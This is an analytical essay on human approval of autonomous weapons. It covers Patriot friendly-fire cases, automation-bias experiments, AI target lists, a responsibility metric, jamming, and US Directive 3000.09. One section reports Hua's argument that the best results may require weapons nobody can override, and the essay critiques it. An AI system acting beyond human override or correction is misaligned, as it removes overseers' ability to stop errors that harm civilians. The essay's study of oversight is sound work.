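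In the second case, someone approved the launch without realising it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the evidence against the track was much easier to recognise in hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days. The published summary gives no error rate, but as an illustration, a classifier that mistook one sortie in 4,000 for a missile would raise about ten false alarms, slightly more than the nine real missiles. The board found the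 largely automatic operating procedure poorly suited to these conditions and recommended more operator oversight and control.

Hawley traced the problem back to before the war, when tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft but the findings did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army had also reduced training after the 1991 Gulf War and put inexperienced people in key positions. In a briefing quoted in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' skills in following the air situation "atrophy". Two of the American crews' eleven engagements in the war destroyed friendly aircraft.

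### Other failures in air defence

Bode and Watts examined the Patriot case alongside three others and a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems. They concluded that decades of automation had left operators with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". The crew has little to do until a situation arises that the machine cannot handle, and then must understand the machine, the airspace and the mistake within seconds. They also argued that routine use of such systems has led militaries to accept this as normal human control, although no government has announced such a standard.

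One of Bode and Watts's cases is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which the crew of an Iranian short-range Tor-M1 battery shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just fired missiles at bases housing American troops and expected retaliation, and the crew had heard several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. By the Iranian account, the operator mistook the airliner for one and tried to get authorisation from a superior, but could not get through. The operator then had about ten seconds to decide, and fired. Bode and Watts could not establish whether the battery was in manual or automatic mode. The claimed mistake suggests manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would probably not have confused them. If so, a human both misidentified the airliner and decided to fire.

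In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, disregarded correct information in the ship's Aegis combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. Deferring to the system would have saved the airliner, so the case is close to the reverse of what happened to the Tornado.

Bode and Watts chose their four cases because each was a failure, so the cases cannot show how often approval works. There is rarely an inquiry when an operator recognises that a false alarm is an airliner and does not fire. The cases do show that a person can hold the final decision, obey every rule and still contribute nothing that would correct the error. Bode and Watts support new international law on human control, but they want it to specify their three conditions, because requiring only that a person be present would not be enough.

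### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Experiments can count the refusals that accident investigators never see. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. Participants answered first. In most rounds an adviser then made a recommendation, which could be wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser at random as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

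People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. On this evidence, a short introductory course could lead operators to rely on the algorithm too much.

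Few such experiments had used military participants. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex.

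Cadets also took into account how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases after advice from a well-tested source and in 4.6 percent after advice from one still in testing. Members of the public responded almost identically to both sources.

The result gives some support to the idea that training can make approval work, but the comparison has weaknesses. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options. People who can't do the task have a good reason to take advice, and adjusting statistically for practice scores may not fully remove this difference. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus, and nobody's life depended on the answer. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved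 that military education caused the difference between the groups' results.

They also found that both groups failed to follow correct advice in roughly 45 percent of trials, and treated this as algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials they counted is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers note that they cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

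The experiment's design probably makes people look more independent than a weapon operator would be. Participants had to commit to an answer before receiving any advice, whereas a Patriot operator starts with the machine's classification. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it does not show how often people overlook a target or danger that the machine did not flag.

### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

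There are claims about how long people in recent wars spent reviewing a machine's suggestions. These machines were recommendation systems, not autonomous weapons, but in each case a person made a decision after the software's output and before the strike, much as a person would under an approval rule for autonomous weapons.

Israel used two programs in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Press reports in April 2024 said that officers spent about twenty seconds on a name from Lavender before authorising a strike. The Israeli military replied that such programs are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the strikes reflected the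 level of confidence in an identification that Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

If that is right, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose the threshold. A low threshold puts more misidentified people on the list, and an analyst who applies the same threshold will approve many of them, even after spending an hour carefully reviewing each name. Twenty seconds would be too short for much independent checking, but that figure is disputed and is not enough on its own to establish how well people reviewed the list.

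In the 2026 war against Iran, the United States used its Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Earlier, a team of about twenty people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff.

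These figures measure how fast information moved and how many people handled it, not how long anyone spent on review. Faster delivery could give a commander more time to think. But having twenty people do the work of two thousand could also mean that each target gets about a hundredth of the human attention, with far fewer people to notice a mistake before it reaches the commander. If the software mostly replaced clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems, the smaller staff would do little harm to control.

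The Pentagon told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. It did not say what that person checks. The same story described a revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, which warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine also envisages future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could catch human errors, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

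To judge either military's claim, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, how many targets they rejected and how many of those rejections were correct. Neither side's public statements include any of these numbers.

### Measuring the operator's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a system's decisions. The model measures causal responsibility, meaning a person's average influence on what happens. Legal and moral responsibility are separate, and a court could hold an operator fully liable even if their measured influence was close to zero.

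The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and let Z be whether the system finally engages it. For a weapon of this kind, the operator's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the machine's classification, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The model attributes all of the remaining uncertainty to the human. If the operator always follows the machine, knowing Y is enough to predict Z, and the ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is 0. If the outcome is independent of the classification, the ratio is 1.

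Suppose the machine recommends engaging half of the objects and sparing the other half, and the operator reverses 5 percent of each kind of recommendation at random. The outcomes still split evenly, so H(Z) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the ratio is about 0.29. If the operator reverses only 1 percent of recommendations, the ratio falls to about 0.08. The table applies the formula to other operators facing the same even split.

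| What the operator does | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 |
| Departs at random from 1 percent, in both directions | 0.08 |
| Vetoes 5 percent of proposed attacks and never adds one | 0.14 |
| Departs at random from 5 percent, in both directions | 0.29 |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the machine recommends | 0 |

The last two rows show that the ratio does not measure good judgement. The operator who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, and the one who reverses every recommendation gets the lowest, because the machine's output still perfectly predicts the outcome.

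The ratio also ignores which recommendations the operator rejects. If a machine makes 1,000 proposals to attack, ten of them aimed at civilian vehicles, and 1,000 recommendations to hold fire, an operator who rejects exactly the ten mistaken proposals scores about 0.04. An operator who rejects ten at random gets the same score but will usually approve all ten mistaken proposals. Rare refusals may be the whole reason for having an operator, yet the formula gives them little weight because they are rare. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that approval is pointless, though it does mean that the machine determined nearly all of the outcomes and that the case for the operator depends on the quality of a few refusals.

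Douer and Meyer then calculated how large the human's share would be if the operator behaved ideally. They assumed that the human and the machine each observe a different property of the object, that each has a given sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from other objects), and that the operator knows how good the machine is and combines the two sources rationally. In their numerical example, one object in five is a target. The human's share falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is between 40 and 60 percent if both are very accurate and between 60 and 80 percent if both are poor.

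In this model the operator's share shrinks because it is rational to defer to a better machine. The model assumes an operator without automation bias, so even if a state removed that bias completely, its operators could still determine very little.

But the operator's share also depends on values. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, but the two require very different amounts of evidence before engaging because the operator and the designers weigh the consequences of a mistake differently. If these thresholds differ more than tenfold, the operator's share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. An operator who considers a civilian death far worse than the software's designers did will overrule the software more often, even if the operator is no better at identifying targets. This gives some support to the argument that approval keeps moral judgement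 in the attack, provided the operator is free to apply a different standard.

Douer and Meyer concluded that demands simply to keep a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. They also warned that operators may be blamed for outcomes they hardly influenced. But their model leaves out time, so it gives the same result for a human in the loop and a human on the loop. It also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and that the human's information is uncorrelated with the machine's. The last assumption overstates the operator's contribution in cases like that of the Patriot crew, whose evidence overlapped heavily with what the computer had already used.

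### Training, time and better interfaces

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this and answer that the failures came from approval done badly. American officials have themselves remarked that a person who reflexively presses a button exercises little judgement. Better training, more time and better displays might restore that judgement, at least for attacks slow enough to allow any review.

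The West Point experiment offers some support for training, but the Army's experience with Patriot after 2003 is less encouraging. Instructors added incidents like the two shootdowns to their courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Army also tried out a new control centre, in which a larger team would share the work that two people had done in a van. Hawley reported in 2007 that in a test of upgraded software after these changes, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. Ten years later Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

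The Army had not fully tried better training. Crews preparing for the software test completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and by 2017 courses were still not substantially longer. Operators also moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley recommended long, hands-on practice with difficult cases instead of drills, but doubted that even good training would make people reliable monitors, because nobody stays alert indefinitely while nothing happens. Bode and Watts likewise call rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea".

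More time helps if it brings new information, as it probably would have in the Tornado case, but it helps much less if nobody uses it to look for independent evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 British postmasters. Those in charge didn't have to decide in seconds, and there was substantial evidence against the system, but they found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

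Research cited in the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues favours displays that make users think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Warnings have a mixed record outside the military. In 2016, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died after ignoring several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts, but the American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation into the update four months later.

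A military could test its own approval step by inserting false targets into exercises without warning, then counting how many the operators reject and how many real targets they reject by mistake. The Defense Science Board recommended similar training for Patriot, with confusing scenarios and unbriefed surprises. Such a test would also show whether operators had any information to check the machine against. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no good way to check the computer, however skilled they were at questioning it, because the equipment that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly had not arrived.

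## The objection that one fixed rule cannot suit every situation

Even well-trained operators with independent evidence can review only a limited number of targets per minute, and only while they have a working link to the weapon. Critics therefore object that a fixed control rule that works for a strike on a parked truck may fail against a salvo of missiles. Some supporters of strict control agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for ICRAC, advised against a uniform protocol for every weapon and use, since milder control might be enough for certain defensive systems and for weapons confined to very limited surroundings. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States also denied that one level of human judgment fits every context.

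The objection combines six arguments of unequal strength. The argument from speed defeats any rule that requires a person to review each target and allows no exceptions. The arguments from jamming, the number of weapons, differences in surroundings and the timing of decisions work mostly against carelessly worded rules. The sixth argument is that human approval can itself do harm, and better drafting answers the ordinary version of it. The broadest version would defeat every approval rule, but only if a prediction about future weapons comes true.

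### Forty missiles in a minute

Suppose that 40 missiles will hit a base within 60 seconds, and that a proper review of each takes 10 seconds. One operator can review only six in that time, so a battery that needs approval for every shot will not fire at the other 34. Reviewing all 40 would take seven operators working in parallel. The attacker chooses the size of the salvo, and the defender needs another operator for every six extra missiles.

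Suppose one of the 40 radar tracks is a friendly aircraft returning home. The operators review the tracks in random order, and we generously assume that they always recognise the aircraft when they reach it.

| Arrangement | Tracks reviewed | Missiles fired at | Chance of firing at the friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each shot | 6 | 5 or 6 of 39 | 0 |
| Seven operators approve each shot | 40 | All 39 | 0 |
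| The battery fires by itself and one operator can veto | 6 | All 39 | 85 percent |
| One operator approves the whole salvo at once | None individually | All 39 | 100 percent |

A single operator manages to review six tracks whether the rule requires approval or only allows a veto. The rule determines what happens to the 34 tracks nobody reviewed. If it requires approval, 33 or 34 missiles get through, and if it only allows a veto, the crew probably shoots down its own aircraft. A commander might accept letting the missiles through if they were heading for an empty runway, but hardly anyone would if they were heading for a barracks.

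The law may not require approval in such a case anyway. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) discusses the work of the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who points out that IHL requires only feasible precautions. Approval of each shot may not be feasible if waiting for it would defeat the purpose of the defence.

The usual reply is to make an exception for defence against incoming munitions, as nearly everyone who proposed an approval rule did. The exception protects the base, but those who make it also concede that the same human act cannot be required every time a weapon is used.

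Another reply is to automate every step except the human decision. Ukraine's defence ministry has described technology that automates up to 95 percent of the work of intercepting a drone, so that the operator only has to designate the target, according to 24 Kanal's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь, украинские дроны вышли на новый уровень работы*, a Ukrainian news report from August 2026. This suits slow drones that arrive a few at a time. In the missile example, it would help only if it also shortened the ten-second review.

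Some people would slow the fighting down instead. The Interagency Institute warned at UN consultations in May 2025 that human control is meaningful only while the tempo of operations stays within human cognitive limits (summarised in Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). Autonomous weapons would themselves add to that tempo. Jürgen Altmann observed in 2004 that if both sides had such weapons, very fast action and reaction would push them towards attacking early (cited in Sauer, 2021, *Stepping back from the brink*). A treaty that kept a person in each attack might ease that pressure, but it would not help a crew whose enemy has already launched.

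A short deadline does not by itself rule out human control. As Just Security noted in an essay on defining meaningful human control, a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying wholly on sensors, and still be in control. But that pilot has only one aircraft to decide about, while the operator at the base has 40 tracks.

### When the link fails

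Approval during flight depends on a link that an enemy can jam, and most of the public evidence on how often this matters comes from the war in Ukraine. Operators there often lose the signal shortly before impact, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, from August 2026, relays his description of the remedy, called target lock. The operator marks the target on the video feed, and the drone's software then tracks it to impact even if the link fails. The link can also fail without jamming, as when the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal, loses the satellite in a steep dive.

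An approval rule permits target lock, because a person chose the target before the link failed, much as a pilot does with a fire-and-forget missile. Target lock would break only a stricter rule, such as ICRAC's condition that someone must be able to abort the attack quickly. But once the link has failed, nobody can call off the strike if the scene changes. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, recognition software in combat can lock on from about one kilometre away on average. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover that distance, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

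CSIS also reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that one or two drones could now do the work of eight or nine. These figures are rough, because CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting good results, and because the forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at an exact point. Even if the true gain is smaller, it comes from navigation, which a rule about approving targets does not restrict.

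An approval rule conflicts with autonomous search when the link fails before anyone has found a target, because the drone would have to turn back or come down without attacking. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian report published by UNN in September 2026, quotes an expert who described an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it then searches for the target by itself. The expert also warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might malfunction on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

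Russia appears to have built drones with no communication link to an operator. On 6 July 2026, one of them killed three civilians near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reported that the drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for such a link. Investigators believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to a chosen place, such as a gas station, and that its software picked the final target there, such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* added that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The account rests on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The reporters photographed computers from two other drones,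 but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

If the account is right, an approval rule would have prohibited the drone's use, unless choosing the gas station counted as choosing the target. Requiring a person to approve the propane tank might not have saved anyone, because the drone hit a building before reaching the tank. A pilot with a video feed might have steered around the building, but that would have been control over the flight rather than approval of a target. An approval rule also would not have stopped an officer from choosing a gas station in a city as a target.

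Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times about trials against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reported that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. These reports seem to conflict with Zhluktenko's statement that every system now deployed keeps a person substantially involved, unless trials do not count as deployment.

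Armies have some ways to keep the operator connected. War Room (2025), a journal of the US Army War College, noted that both sides had adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot cut, though countermeasures were already in development. When no link will hold, defenders of an approval rule can answer that the army should not use the weapon there. That answer is consistent, but it means forgoing some attacks, mainly searches for moving targets far behind a jammed front. A country with fewer soldiers than its enemy may refuse to forgo them, particularly if the enemy ignores the rule. Jamming therefore limits what an army can do under an approval rule, but only a rule that requires contact until impact becomes unworkable.

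### One person, many weapons

Ukraine also wants autonomy because it has too few people. Nikita Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told reporters that autonomous functions let one operator control more systems at once, which matters to a country fighting a larger army. Requiring a person to approve each target may limit how many systems one operator can control.

The size of the problem depends on how often the weapons find a possible target. Suppose each drone finds one every ten minutes and a review takes 30 seconds. Twenty drones would then take up all of one operator's time. If five drones find targets at once, the last waits two minutes for its review to begin. A loitering munition can usually circle for that long, although its target may drive away, but defenders cannot wait two minutes to stop a missile heading for their base. An approval rule therefore limits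 how many weapons one person can supervise, but it still allows the attacks.

Reviewing would take less time in total than the argument implies. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to CSIS. If each one needed a single 30-second approval, the reviews would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people. The difficulty is having someone free at the right moment with enough information to refuse. An army could add operators quickly, since CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. But learning when to distrust a drone's classifications takes much longer, as the Patriot crews showed.

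A carelessly drafted approval rule would let a commander assign 200 drones to one operator and accept an approval every three seconds. Drafters could prevent this without giving up the approval requirement, either by limiting the number of weapons per operator or by prohibiting attacks on any target that nobody has time to review.

### The open sea and the city

At the consultations in May 2025, Ireland argued that weapons in places with very few civilians, such as the open sea, might need less direct control than weapons in a city. It also called for more human judgement where targets are harder to tell apart. By this reasoning, a single approval rule would be too strict at sea and too lax in a city.

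A rule that is stricter than necessary does little harm when there is time and a working link, because an officer needs only half a minute to confirm that a ship is the enemy frigate. When there is no time or no link, the objection is really about speed or jamming. The sea is not always a simple environment either, since the Vincennes was at sea when it shot down an airliner.

The risk that a fixed rule will be too lax in a city is more serious. An operator may confirm that a figure on the screen carries a rifle without knowing that there is a family behind the wall. The operator's approval is not enough in that case, but a rule requiring it can set a minimum that other rules add to. International humanitarian law would still require a proportionality assessment and feasible precautions.

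Taken together, though, speed and surroundings mean that no single compulsory act can suit every situation. Switching the battery on is quick enough for missile defence, but a rule that required only this would protect almost nobody in a city. If the rule instead required several minutes of studying the target and its surroundings, it would be thorough enough for a city but would leave the base undefended. Drafters have to allow an exception or accept one of those failures.

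Human Rights Watch distrusts the idea of adjusting the level of human control to the place where a weapon is used. In its statement to the consultations, it recalled that proponents of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, often said these weapons would be safe to use against tanks in a desert. Once states had the weapons, they used them repeatedly in cities and towns. Human Rights Watch would therefore let the level of human control determine which places are suitable.

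The precedent is a good reason not to rely on assurances about where an army will use a weapon, which is what the proponents in Human Rights Watch's account were offering. It is weaker evidence against a binding limit that inspectors could check.

### Decisions made before the last step

Ekelhof objects that a rule about the last step overlooks most of the points where people exercise control. In the F-16 attack described earlier, the pilot bombed a compound through thick cloud after other people had vetted the target. Ekelhof adds in an ICRC post that when the risk to civilians is low, a pilot may have permission to strike without calling tactical command. Ekelhof calls this distributed control, because several people make the critical decisions at different times.

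People debating meaningful human control tend to assume that whoever operates a weapon today controls it, and then ask how to preserve that control. If F-16 pilots never had it, a treaty built on that assumption could condemn routine bombing or, worse, approve an attack based on poor intelligence because the pilot pressed a switch. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) warned that rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law, and concluded that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Ekelhof would rather ask how a military organisation ensures control over its critical decisions.

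Human Rights Watch agreed that absolute control is unnecessary but argued that people must exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". It reasoned that the proportionality rule weighs expected harm against military advantage, and both can change quickly. If staff approve a strike on a radar on Monday and families fleeing the fighting have camped beside it by Wednesday, Monday's assessment, however careful, no longer establishes whether the strike is proportionate.

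This reply shows that someone must keep the assessment up to date, but not that it has to be the pilot or the weapon's operator. An officer at headquarters with a fresh image of the site may be much better placed to do it. The reply also doesn't establish how recent the assessment must be. A limit of an hour might suit a building but not a moving truck.

Ekelhof's account also fits autonomous weapons less well than it fits the F-16. The staff who planned the F-16 bombing had studied the specific compound to be hit. But when a munition searches for any radar of a certain type, all the early phases of targeting can go well without anyone having judged the object it strikes.

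A better rule would therefore require a person with current information to choose or approve each target, and let the armed forces decide who does this and where. The F-16 attack could meet this rule, provided someone had checked the compound recently enough, but an unsupervised search for radars would not. Ekelhof's argument defeats a rule that locates control in the operator's last act, but it does not defeat this one.

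### When approval does harm

Automation bias can lead operators to approve targets without properly checking them, and this would still satisfy a rule that requires only approval. The rule can then make matters worse, because a commander who believes that someone is checking targets may take fewer precautions elsewhere. A better-worded rule can specify what the operator must know, protect enough time for the review and give the operator authority to refuse, although inspectors will find these conditions harder to check than the approval itself.

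Hua argues, more radically, that human control may reduce compliance with IHL even when the human takes the job seriously. The argument concerns future weapons that use machine learning to choose among courses of action, and starts from the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians. In Hua's view, meaningful human control has no independent standing in existing law and matters only if it helps people meet such duties.

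Such weapons might process far more intelligence than a person could, and faster. Their reasoning might also be so opaque that a supervisor could not spot a fault in time. Hua also warns of "reverse automation bias", a tendency to override a machine because its choice looks strange. The analogy is with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found moves that human experts had not considered. A weapon might likewise find an attack that spares more civilians but looks wrong to its supervisor.

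In Hua's example, the weapon plans a strike on target X that will kill ten civilians. The supervisor overrides it and attacks target Y, which looks more lawful. In the published article, the attack on Y kills fewer than ten civilians, which would make the supervisor right, but the argument works only if it kills more than ten.

Margulies proposed that a weapon should request human review in riskier settings, such as cities with civilians present, and that people should be able to override it at any time. Hua thinks even this may be too much human control, and that the best results may sometimes require a weapon nobody can override. Hua instead builds on a test by another lawyer, Alan Schuller, under which a person may use the weapon if its compliance with IHL is reasonably predictable, and no one has to approve its attacks. Hua would add a duty to program the weapon for the highest feasible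 probability of compliance, and to test it with different operators, since people can make the combined system less predictable. People would then exercise control mostly during design, testing and verification.

People do sometimes override machines wrongly, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But Hua offers no field data on learning weapons, and accepts that in 2020 deep learning was used in targeting only to assist human operators. The comparison with Go is also weak in an important respect, because a program can score its own play by who wins, whereas there is no agreed way to score an attack. The law gives no formula for proportionality, so the designers would have to choose one, and their choice could be the mistake that a supervisor needs to correct.

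Hua's example also depends on a supervisor who redirects the attack. If the supervisor could only approve or refuse a target, a refusal would stop the strike on X, and nobody would attack Y without a new assessment. A refusal can still lead to deaths if the enemy uses the time to kill people. But drafters can remove the danger in the example by separating the power to refuse a target from the power to substitute another.

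The case for an approval rule depends largely on how often the machine is right when it and the supervisor disagree. Margulies called the value of human input an empirical question, and trials could measure it for a given weapon and setting. If machines proved right in nearly all disagreements with supervisors, including those over civilians, the rule would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds. Its supporters would have to argue that a person should make the decision however accurate the machine is.

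### Checking compliance

The main reason to keep a fixed rule, even with all the exceptions and conditions above, is that outsiders can check whether it was followed. This would be harder if states were only required to use whatever control suits the circumstances. After six strikes on radars, an inspector with reliable logs can establish whether a person approved each one before impact. To decide whether the control was appropriate, the inspector would also need to know what the commander knew about the area, how reliable the weapon was and how urgent the attack seemed. Armies keep much of this secret, and reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

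An investigator can see from the wreckage whether a drone had an antenna, and a drone without one cannot receive an approval after launch. It could still be flying to a particular target that a person had picked before launch, so its code matters too. Investigators read the code of the drones at Zaporizhzhia and said it showed what kinds of object the drones had been trained to attack. They could read it only because nobody had encrypted it. Ukraine encrypts its own drone software to stop Russia from copying it, according to CSIS, and if other armies do the same, inspectors will have less evidence.

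Several governments also criticised "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the flexible standard in the UN's rolling text. At the May 2025 consultations, Russia called the term subjective, the United States said it would leave more room for different interpretations, and South Korea wanted a footnote or a one-page explanation if the term stayed. These criticisms do not amount to support for a fixed rule, since the United States has also consistently opposed fixed thresholds, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* observed, and Russia wanted states to choose their own forms of control.

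Article 36 replied that the phrase is shorthand, and that more specific obligations would give it content. Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defended open-ended principles in an essay on the Red Cross blog. Like Crootof, he pointed to those already in the law of war. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), a version of the same essay, warned that rules based on today's technology will become outdated. This is less of a risk for a rule that specifies a human act than for one that specifies a type of sensor or software, although the act may come to matter less as machines improve.

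Flexible standards are also easier to erode. An army under pressure can decide that a little less control is appropriate, then reduce it again a month later, without openly violating the standard. Under a fixed rule, the army would have to break the rule, lie about what it was doing or persuade other states to change it. The weakness of this argument is that an operator can follow a fixed rule without thinking, especially when the rule requires an act that is easy to verify.

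Exceptions can bring back the vagueness that a fixed rule is meant to avoid. If the rule exempts any attack in which there is "no time" for approval, the commander decides what "no time" means, and a poorly staffed unit will run out of time more often than a well-staffed one. An exemption only for attacks on munitions already in flight would leave less to argue about, because an inspector could check what the unit fired at.

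## The United States standard of appropriate human judgment

The United States has regulated autonomous weapons since 2012 through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive also requires senior officials to review some weapons before the armed forces develop or field them. It has never specified an act that a person must perform in an attack.

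The standard mentions commanders as well as operators, so judgement during planning can count towards it. It concerns what a weapon must allow, and does not by itself oblige anyone to exercise judgement. Separate provisions require whoever authorises, directs or operates a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, and require the armed services to certify that operators have had training in exercising judgement. Neither the standard nor these provisions require a person to look at each target.

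Every weapon under the directive must also go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for further input. The controls must show trained operators which actions the weapon will perform and how to switch its functions on and off. For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles also require a way to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, but they do not specify that an operator must be able to do this during an attack.

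The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, since the risk would be lowest if the weapon never fired. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. The standard therefore does not apply to anti-vehicle mines, although they operate with no human in the loop.

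### Which weapons need senior approval

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a second group of three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Formal development starts only after the early design work, so engineers can experiment for some time without approval from these officials. But a prototype that troops use in operations counts as fielded and needs approval.

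Some weapons skip the senior review and go through ordinary procurement. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because they engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Supervised autonomous weapons that fire only at objects are exempt when they defend a base or vessel with people on it against sudden or massed attacks, or when they defend drones and other uncrewed craft. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt.

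For the six radar-hunting munitions in the earlier example, the need for a review depends on what the operator selects. If the operator assigns each munition a known radar, and the munition has no autonomous mode, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. It is still exempt if its seeker locks on only after launch, as long as the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen radar will be in view. But if the munitions may strike any radar of a certain model that they find, they are autonomous and need both approvals, because the directive does not treat a type of object as a selected group. Once officials have approved the weapon, nobody has to approve the six radars, unless the officials decided that appropriate judgement requires it for this weapon.

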